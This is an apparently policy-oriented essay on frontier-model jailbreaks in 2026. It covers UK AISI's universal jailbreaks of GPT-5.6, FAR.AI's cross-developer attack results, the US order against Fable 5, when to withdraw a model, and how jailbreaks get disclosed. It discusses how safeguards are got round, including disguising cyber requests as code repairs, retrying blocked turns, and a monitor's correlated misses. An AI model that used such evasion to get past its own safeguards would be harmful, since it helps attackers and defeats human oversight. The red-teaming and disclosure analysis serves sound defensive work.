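The baseline may move quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of hacking ability on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, could not complete a range that simulated industrial equipment and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. But its results on the ranges were still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so the institute expected it to do better with more computation.

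Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that by December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the institute's hardest range, a simulated network of a company producing sensitive commercial research. A jailbreak that gave any user such abilities would deserve the top score for capability gain, provided attackers had no other tool as good. If a model with the same abilities and weak safeguards later became widely available, the same jailbreak would fall to CJS-0, even though far more people could then break into a company's network.

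## When to withdraw a model: GPT-5.6 compared with Fable 5

Even if people agreed on how serious a jailbreak is, they could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model, because withdrawal also does harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, less than four weeks after the order that took Fable 5 offline. British government testers had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of their tests, while according to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

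### The British jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

OpenAI describes the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) tests in one paragraph of its July system card. The institute would report jailbreaks, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards, and the institute would try again. Each time, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept an agent working through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill.

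By the launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks in UK AISI's reports. That wording leaves open whether every fix worked, and OpenAI doesn't mention a final round of testing in which UK AISI failed to jailbreak the model. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so OpenAI had addressed the known techniques, but the weakness behind them remained.

A criminal would probably find it harder to do the same than the institute's speed suggests. The institute's testers could read the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this information, but they wouldn't need it to use a finished jailbreak that had leaked.

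OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards, though this result covers only that one jailbreak.

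OpenAI had released a model in this state before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that UK AISI took six hours in April to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final version because of an error in the setup OpenAI gave it. GPT-5.5 was still available in late June.

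OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-5.6 rests largely on the number of steps in a serious cyberattack. OpenAI reasons that an agent needs dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort required would rise exponentially if an attacker had to find a separate jailbreak for each one. If each turn had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, for instance, the chance of fifty successes in a row would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this assumes that a single block ends the attempt. An attacker who can retry blocked turns needs only about 56 tries on average (50/0.9). The protection therefore depends on OpenAI closing sessions or suspending accounts, and a universal jailbreak that works turn after turn removes most of it.

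The other part of the argument is that GPT-5.6 was not dangerous enough for a jailbreak to be catastrophic. OpenAI rated its cyber capability "High", one level below the top, because it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It was clearly better than GPT-5.5 against weaker targets. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once inside.

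### Washington's part in the release

The public got GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the first customers did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, says the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number at roughly 20 and said the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

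During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies make their own release decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market. OpenAI agreed to the preview but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users".

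It is unclear whether CAISI knew about the British jailbreaks. The safeguards section of the June system card doesn't mention them, and they first appear in the July version. The July summary adds that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which suggests OpenAI tightened them during the preview. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the versions OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August have the same safeguards.

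### The same attacks on four developers' models

UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 are hard to compare, because the institute had different access to each model and was still working on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. FAR.AI's leaderboard study, published in August, is a better basis for comparison. Timm and colleagues tested each model on up to 360 harmful requests, using the same pool of attacks built from 67 known techniques. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful aim. The other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, so that an attacker couldn't make them acceptable just by leaving out the motive.

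The study's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the 72 requests in each field. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

| Developer and model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert's combinations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
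| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker had FAR.AI's software. The true number of jailbreaks may be higher, since in a check against human labels the automated judge missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. In biology, the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for its predecessor.

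The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks than they seem. If 0.3% of possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of working ones could exist. Timm and colleagues also did not test agents or attacks that adapt to a model's replies. UK AISI had found its jailbreaks of Sol under conditions much more favourable to the attacker.

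In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two families of adaptive attack succeeded on 2.72% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 5.76% of those to Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate was highest against the later Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, though the researchers used a different attacking model against it.

FAR.AI's comparison weakens the case for withdrawing only one model. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model can "shop around" for another. The two models that US officials interrupted or delayed in June were the two that resisted every attack in the study. The June order applied only to Anthropic.

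How much this matters depends on what the other models can do, which FAR.AI did not measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five attackers who lose access to one model switch to another, and the rest give up. If the second model gives them 90% as much help, withdrawing the first prevents 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of the harm. If it gives them only 10% as much, withdrawal prevents 92%. Weak safeguards on other models are therefore a good argument against withdrawing a model only if those other models are about as capable.

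### Arguments for and against withdrawal

The argument for withdrawing first, which US officials more or less adopted in June, is that a developer can switch a model back on within hours, but nobody can take back a working exploit once an attacker has it. A prompt that unblocks a model can also spread to thousands of people in a day, and the facts are least certain at the start. If there were a 5% chance that a new jailbreak would cause 200 units of harm a day, and a 95% chance that it would cause none, the expected harm would be 10 units a day. Suspending the model for a few days could be worthwhile to avoid that, even though the alarm would usually turn out to be false.

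Applied strictly, however, this rule would take every leading model offline. Someone can nearly always report a jailbreak of uncertain severity, and UK AISI expected to keep finding them in GPT-5.6. The rule is workable only if the suspension has a time limit and someone uses that time to test how severe the jailbreak is. A suspension can also cause permanent losses. For example, a criminal might find a flaw in a hospital's software that the hospital would have found first if the model had been available.

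Others would withdraw a model only if the jailbreak gives attackers a large advantage over existing tools and the developer cannot contain it. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 are consistent with this view, since they classify finding a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models would miss it. The security experts who protested against the June order argued similarly. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they conceded Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that the models were uniquely so.

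This position avoids pointless withdrawals, and FAR.AI's results support its focus on alternatives. Its weakness is that somebody has to measure the advantage, and in the first hours of a dispute the developer usually has both the best information and the strongest interest in a low estimate. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants more regulation of AI, accepted that restrictions on leading models may sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop that such decisions need "a transparent, risk-based process" and that Congress should create one by law.

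The third view is that withdrawal harms defenders more than attackers, so the model should stay available. Katie Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the real danger is existing software flaws, which remain when a model can no longer find them. Attackers can keep using foreign and open-weight models, while a company that follows the rules loses its best tool. She compares the controls to 1990s American export limits on strong encryption, which led browsers and websites to use weak ciphers that attackers could break.

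OpenAI makes a narrower version of this argument. It says its tests show that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that broad access therefore does more good than harm for now. But the evidence seems to have become less favourable between June and July. One passage in the June system card compared defence with "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the July card, that passage compares defence with carrying out complete, autonomous attacks on hardened targets, which could be true of a model that is good at attacking ordinary targets.

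OpenAI itself warns that the defenders' advantage may shrink. By December its GPT-6 Astra models had completed UK AISI's hardest simulated network, so we can't assume that an argument that was reasonable for GPT-5.6 also applies to them. Defenders also need time to write and test a repair for what a model finds and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs to find only one machine without it. Moussouris is probably right about jailbreaks that add little to existing tools, as Amazon's apparently did. But a model that gives attackers a large new advantage could help them more than it helps defenders until defenders have had time to catch up.

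### Measures short of withdrawal

A developer who doubts that a model is safe can restrict it without switching it off. CNAS suggests stronger responses as the risk grows, starting with patching a single jailbreak, then changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to verified users, and finally cutting off public access. The main options differ in how quickly they work and whom they burden.

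| Measure | How soon it works | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| New or stricter classifier | Days to weeks | Programmers and researchers with harmless requests |
| Sending flagged requests to a weaker model | At once, if a classifier recognises them | Users with difficult but legitimate work |
| Verified access | Quickly for people already approved, slowly for everyone else | Small organisations and independent researchers |
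| Limits on agents | Probably within hours | Companies that use agents for long tasks |
| Closer monitoring | At once, but it acts mostly after the fact | Everyone whose records the developer keeps, and users it wrongly flags |

**A new classifier** is the most precise of these. Anthropic trained one against Amazon's technique and had it ready when the government lifted the order, 18 days after imposing it. Negotiations took some of that time, so the technical work may have been faster. The extra false alarms need not be permanent, because a developer can widen the safety margin in an emergency and narrow it again once it understands the problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update to a different classifier, which then blocked far fewer harmless biology requests than it had at launch.

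**Sending requests to a weaker model** limits the damage from a mistake in either direction, because an honest user still gets an answer. Fable 5 does this automatically, while OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The weaker model may be easier to jailbreak, as Opus 4.8 was in the red-team study, so this protects people only if that model has little dangerous knowledge.

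Rerouting also depends on recognising the request. Amazon's researchers had presented their work as ordinary code repairs, and the classifiers did not catch it. To be sure of stopping the technique on 12 June, Anthropic might have had to send all debugging requests to Opus 4.8. That would have been a serious loss for programmers, but a smaller one than losing Fable 5 entirely.

**Verified access** helps distinguish defenders from criminals who make the same request, which most safeguards cannot do. Individuals can join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme by proving their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. Members get help with tasks such as analysing malicious software, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

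A developer can't build such a system during a crisis. In July, Anthropic still lacked one good enough for it to allow penetration testing in Fable 5. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. A small town's water company, for example, may have neither a security team nor the time to apply.

**Limits on agents** could mean capping the number of steps in a task or turning off some tools. If OpenAI is right that serious attacks take dozens or hundreds of turns, this would remove much of the danger without affecting ordinary questions. UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 supports the idea, because it worked better for single answers than for long tasks. OpenAI already blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents for users outside its access programme. A blanket cap would be much less precise, because it would also restrict the long tasks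 that companies pay for. It also wouldn't help if a single answer were dangerous enough by itself.

**Closer monitoring** burdens users least while they work, but it does not reliably prevent the first harmful answer. OpenAI's real-time monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber examples and 94.8% of the biological examples in a deliberately difficult test. If misses were independent, three harmful cyber requests in a row would get past it less than 1% of the time. With a good jailbreak, misses are not independent, because a disguise that worked once will probably work again.

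Monitoring is more useful over a longer period. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to stricter settings, ask its owner to apply for verified access, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give each user an identifier, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, which should let the other measures begin sooner.

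### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures, and withdrawal itself, depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can copy them and run the model independently. The developer can delete the original download and stop serving the model, but it can't find the copies or switch them off.

In FAR.AI's study, for example, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write hundreds of dangerous test requests and help draw up the marking schemes. They also used open-weight models to check how dangerous the requests were, because commercial models frequently refused.

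The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to make the decision before release, when nobody yet knows which jailbreaks people will find. The developer should assume that someone will remove every safeguard and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. A hosted model can meet a lower standard because its developer can correct a mistake. Withdrawing a hosted model also does less good when published weights offer the same capabilities, since those capabilities will remain available.

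### What American and European law allow

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models on 2 June, ten days before the government acted against Fable 5. It gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework through which developers could consult the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered.

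Sources differ on the timetable. The law firm Pillsbury says developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* counts the 30 days back from the public release, which would give officials less of a head start.

On either reading, the framework gives officials no power to withdraw a model. The order encourages early access but does not require it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it expressly disclaims any intention to create compulsory licensing or approval. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this does not restrict the model itself. The government had to use export law to force Anthropic to act, and no court has ruled on whether that was lawful.

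The resulting system is less voluntary in practice than on paper. OpenAI accepted a limited preview that it said it did not want. Moussouris writes that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, then called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

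*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. The article sets no specific threshold for withdrawal beyond the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

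This power has been in force since 2 August 2026, so it is available in December, but much of the rest of the Act is not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The same package has banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images since 2 December 2026, but this ban is unrelated to jailbreaks of otherwise lawful models.

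In practice, the Commission's AI Office plans to start with discussion. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where those are not enough. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal as a step for serious cases. If a provider offers to fix a problem during the talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

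The European procedure would have given Anthropic more of what it asked for in June, including a legal basis and a technical evaluation. But it may be too slow for a jailbreak that spreads in a day, although the article makes the preliminary dialogue optional. It applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could remain on sale elsewhere. For an open-weight model, a recall could bind the developer and hosting companies, but it would not retrieve the copies on private computers.

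### A test for both models

The arguments come down to four quantities. The first two, a jailbreak's gain over alternatives and its exposure (how many attackers have it or could soon get it), determine how much harm a withdrawal prevents each day. The time to fix determines how long that benefit lasts. The cost of absence includes a daily loss to defenders and other users, as well as a one-off cost, such as the disruption to companies that have built products on the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

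(h − c) × T > F

where h is the expected harm it prevents per day, c is the daily cost of absence, T is the number of days until a fix, and F is the one-off cost. With invented values of h = 5, c = 3 and F = 10, withdrawal makes sense only if the fix will take more than five days. If it will take two, the developer should leave the model running and repair it. If h is smaller than c, no withdrawal is worthwhile, however long the fix takes.

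Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why delaying a release is easier to justify than withdrawing a model. Before release, few people depend on the model, so F is close to zero. Because h is an average over what the jailbreak might turn out to do, it already includes uncertainty and can fall sharply once testers rule out the worst possibilities.

| | Fable 5 on 12 June | GPT-5.6 Sol before 9 July |
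|---|---|---|
| Gain over alternatives | None in the results Amazon reported, but possibly large on harder code | Nearly all of Sol's ability, which was well above GPT-5.5's on one attack simulation |
| Exposure | A public model, which several companies had reportedly jailbroken | About 20 customers, and jailbreaks reported privately by testers |
| Time to fix | 18 days for one technique, including negotiations | Specific jailbreaks addressed by launch, but similar ones expected |
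| Cost of absence | High, because customers already relied on it, though Opus 4.8 was still available | Lower, because the public had never had it and could use GPT-5.5 |

The case for suspending Fable 5 depended on whether Amazon's technique worked on flaws that weaker models miss. A suspension of a few days might have been justifiable on 12 June if officials had used it to find out. Once tests had shown that weaker models could match the reported results, the expected harm was much lower, and only evidence that the technique worked on flaws those models miss could have justified keeping Fable 5 offline. No such evidence has become public. Based on what is known, 19 days was too long, and temporary limits on agents and debugging would have been a better response.

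UK AISI's partial jailbreak was arguably more concerning than Amazon's, because it drew answers about attacking computer systems that the safeguards were plainly meant to block. But it was unreliable over long tasks, which again suggests restricting agents first.

The same test supports delaying GPT-5.6. Its jailbreaks were broader than anything publicly reported for Fable 5 and worked over long tasks, and waiting two weeks did relatively little harm. Severity alone does not explain why the government treated Fable 5 more harshly, since the Fable 5 finding was less serious. The difference makes more sense given that Fable 5 was already public and that Anthropic disputed the need to act, while OpenAI agreed to a limited release.

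The public release on 9 July is harder to judge. It raised the exposure from about 20 customers to anyone with an account while UK AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks. But Sol gave attackers a moderate advantage over what they could already use, since GPT-5.5 had also had a universal jailbreak and Sol could not break into well-defended networks by itself. The release was defensible if OpenAI could block each new jailbreak within days, but the system card gives no figures for how quickly it does so. If someone published a universal jailbreak that worked over long tasks and OpenAI had not blocked it within a few days, the test would favour turning off Sol's agent functions, and withdrawing the model if that failed.

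## Reporting a jailbreak: who is told, and in what order

The British testers who jailbroke GPT-5.6 reported their techniques to OpenAI, which worked on fixes before the public launch. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US Treasury Secretary two days after the model came out, and the order against Anthropic followed the next day. The two cases differed partly in who heard about the problem and how long they had to deal with it. Software security has had customs for reporting flaws for decades, but they only partly suit jailbreaks.

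### How people disclose software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the developer and stays silent while the developer confirms and fixes it. The finder then publishes the details on a date they have both agreed to. Suppose a student notices that a library's website shows her any member's address if she changes a number in the link. She tells the company that makes the software, which takes three weeks to fix the flaw. She then publishes an account, and other libraries learn that they need the update.

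Without an agreed date, a developer might do nothing. Anthropic aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days, and details of less severe flaws after 45 days. It may publish at a different time if a patch comes out or it sees a compelling security reason.

When many companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator can deal with all the companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper point out that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

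### Where jailbreaks fit badly

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Reporting it to only one developer leaves the others' models vulnerable, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

The fix may also be partial, since a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work. Both sides may then never be able to agree that the problem is over, which makes it harder to choose a publication date.

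Anyone who reads a jailbreak report that includes a working prompt can copy it, whereas a software advisory can name the faulty version without explaining how to exploit it. The evidence that the prompt works may also be dangerous, if it includes the model's instructions for making a weapon.

Publication also does less for users. The libraries in the example needed to know about the flaw so that they would install the update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Publication mainly helps other developers, researchers, and people who want to know whether companies keep their promises, and most of them need the results but not the prompt. Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models, because downloaded copies stay vulnerable after any embargo ends.

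### The June reports

Amazon probably told Anthropic about its finding before it told the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and that the matter escalated when Andy Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials on 11 June. The account of the call comes from two people familiar with Amazon, so the claim that Anthropic heard first may also come from Amazon's side. Herrera and Nolan don't date the notification, and Anthropic's statements don't give the date it received the report or the sender.

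Even if Amazon did tell Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days before officials heard. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon's researchers were testing the newly released model, which came out on 9 June. Anthropic's own policy would normally give another company 30 days to deal with a serious flaw.

Anthropic had the report by the evening of 12 June, when it said it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The words "we believe" suggest that officials had not confirmed which report they were acting on.

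Herrera and Nolan report that the government let Anthropic choose between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Other accounts say it only demanded their removal. Even if Anthropic had the choice, it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in the 90 minutes it says it had, so in practice it could only switch the models off or refuse.

Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 is also unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon's decision to tell officials looks less like an attempt to bypass Anthropic. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. It is also not known whether Amazon and Anthropic had agreed on a time for a fix, or whether the other companies that called officials had contacted Anthropic first.

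The most important unknown is whether attackers were already using the technique. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Finders and developers commonly shorten the private period when attackers are exploiting a flaw, so proof that the group had used the jailbreak would best justify the government's haste.

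Amazon seems to have followed the first step of the software norm by reporting privately to the developer, but the later steps were not followed. The government acted without first agreeing with Anthropic on how serious the finding was. Anthropic and Katie Moussouris also described the technique publicly before there was a fix, though both denied that it exposed a dangerous flaw.

Reporting the jailbreak more methodically might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Jassy raised the finding on a call scheduled for something else, which suggests he was improvising more than carrying out a plan to bypass Anthropic.

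### Whether to tell a government first

A developer can repair only its own model, but a government can warn banks and hospitals, ask other developers to check their models, and look in its intelligence for signs that attackers know the technique. No single developer could have acted on Jassy's worry about all the leading models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, however, was already leading the government's response to Mythos because attacks using it might endanger the financial system. Governments also provide a check on developers, who may play down or ignore a report.

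European law sets a precedent for telling governments early, though not for telling them before the developer. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the rules for security research, describes reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that apply from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report an actively exploited flaw to the authorities within 24 hours, send an assessment within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days. These duties apply only when someone is exploiting the flaw, and they fall on the manufacturer, which by then already knows about it.

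The main argument against telling a government first is that officials can't repair the model, so work on a fix can't start until the developer also knows about the jailbreak. Officials can also impose penalties or shut a model down before anyone has checked the finding. Some agencies have mixed motives too. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep a useful technique secret.

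Harsh reactions can also discourage people from reporting. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government. Outside researchers who value a model could also become less open if they fear that their report will get it banned.

Governments may also lack the staff to judge a report. The director of CAISI resigned in July. *Policy Pulse* reports that he or she was the third director the centre had lost in six months, and that the White House had left the centre out of a new programme for coordinating AI safety.

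On balance, the finder should usually tell the developer first. If the technique gives attackers a large new ability, or if someone is already using it, the finder should tell the government on the same day. If the developer doesn't respond, the finder should tell the government soon afterwards. The report should go to technical staff who can test it. In June, Amazon could have sent the same document to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time. The government would still have had its warning, and both sides would have known which evidence they were arguing about.

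### A coordinated report in 2025

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had already tried its usual method on jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two techniques that David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had reported. It lists eight services as vulnerable to the first, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven as vulnerable to the second. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own but thought the shared weakness increased the risk.

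CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

The only reply in the note is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. It said the internal details its model had seemed to reveal were made up, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note has no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and lists their status as unknown.

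The rest of the note doesn't fit these entries well, and a reader can't tell from it which developers had fixed the problem. It says that various unnamed developers had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It records DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak but also lists it among the affected services. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of vulnerable services, but Microsoft has no entry of its own.

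Still, two researchers reached at least seven developers through one organisation, CERT/CC, and no developer could postpone publication indefinitely. But CERT/CC could not make the developers answer, and it had no version numbers to show that a service was now safe.

### Pliny's public claims

The researcher known as Pliny tends to publicise jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately, and did so with Fable 5 in June. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026), Anthropic responded that the method got around the model's refusals in conversation but did not disable the separate classifiers, and that nobody had verified any dangerous output.

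OffSeq recorded the dispute on the morning of 12 June, hours before the export order. Officials acted on Amazon's private claim rather than Pliny's public one. Amazon's standing with the government probably mattered, as did the code its researchers had obtained, which exploited a flaw.

In July Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it, citing fear of further bans. It is unclear whether the technique worked, whether any developer received it, or what happened next. Keeping a technique secret protects the public from people who would copy it, but the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and someone less careful may find it too.

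### One prompt and many developers

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, found a universal jailbreak prompt in September 2025 while building a tool for safety research. Within days it had worked on three of four leading models. Later tests covered 23 models from seven developers. The nine most vulnerable gave fully harmful answers to between 84% and 100% of 179 requests, while the newer Anthropic models tested gave none.

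Barton-Cooper began reporting the prompt that month but had trouble finding people to report it to. Some developers had no channel for jailbreaks, and others had rules that made it difficult to tell their competitors about it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that they often had to go through personal contacts, which most researchers don't have.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, at its address for reporting model problems. The message included screenshots of several very harmful replies, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Newer Grok models resisted the prompt far better, but xAI has not confirmed whether the report had anything to do with the improvement.

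By September 2026, a year after the discovery, some developers had fixed the problem and others had released new models without fixing it. Barton-Cooper published the results for each model but kept the prompt private, offering more detail to affected developers and government testing institutes. This seems a sensible compromise, since readers could see which models were weak without being able to attack them. But Barton-Cooper had to decide alone what was safe to publish, without a coordinator to consult or an agreed deadline to enforce.

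### Where researchers can report

According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. What a researcher may say afterwards depends on the subject. The terms below were current at various points between April and August and may have changed since. They come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* and, for the cyber programme, Gleave and Barton-Cooper's article.

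| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for each new one | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI, universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $25,000 for the first | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |

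OpenAI has since moved its biological programme to GPT-5.6 and still requires a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, only the first person to get answers to all five test questions could claim the full reward. Someone who succeeded a day later might have received a smaller sum or nothing, but the agreement would still have applied to them.

OpenAI's broader bounty programme for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers researchers to occasional private campaigns instead. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* notes a possible exception for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

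Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried these tools. They could mark a reply as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the technique that produced it and got no confirmation that anyone had read the complaint. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

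Secrecy has a purpose, because a biological jailbreak can yield dangerous instructions and publishing it too early may help someone use them. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic forbids researchers to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws, such as a bug in its website. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute Anthropic's more open cyber programme to the pressure the company came under in June, not to a difference in risk. The timing makes this plausible, although Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous to release.

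Non-disclosure agreements create a problem when models from different companies share a weakness. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think it is unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company under such an agreement may warn another. The cautious choice is to say nothing, which leaves the other company's users exposed.

Researchers outside the bounty programmes face other risks. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and the legal protections that companies offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Even for ordinary flaws, those protections usually apply to claims under anti-hacking laws, not to claims over trade secrets or contracts. *Policy Pulse* reports that in July a federal judge ordered a security firm to take down iPhone research it had published, in a case involving trade secrets and a contract.

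An older notice from Anthropic invited anyone, including people outside its bounty, to email reports of model safety problems. But an email address is of limited use if the company doesn't promise to reply. Legal scholars cited by Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that a written record of a known risk could later help people who sue the company for negligence, which may give developers a reason not to make that promise.

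### Two plans for a shared system

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to make four changes immediately:

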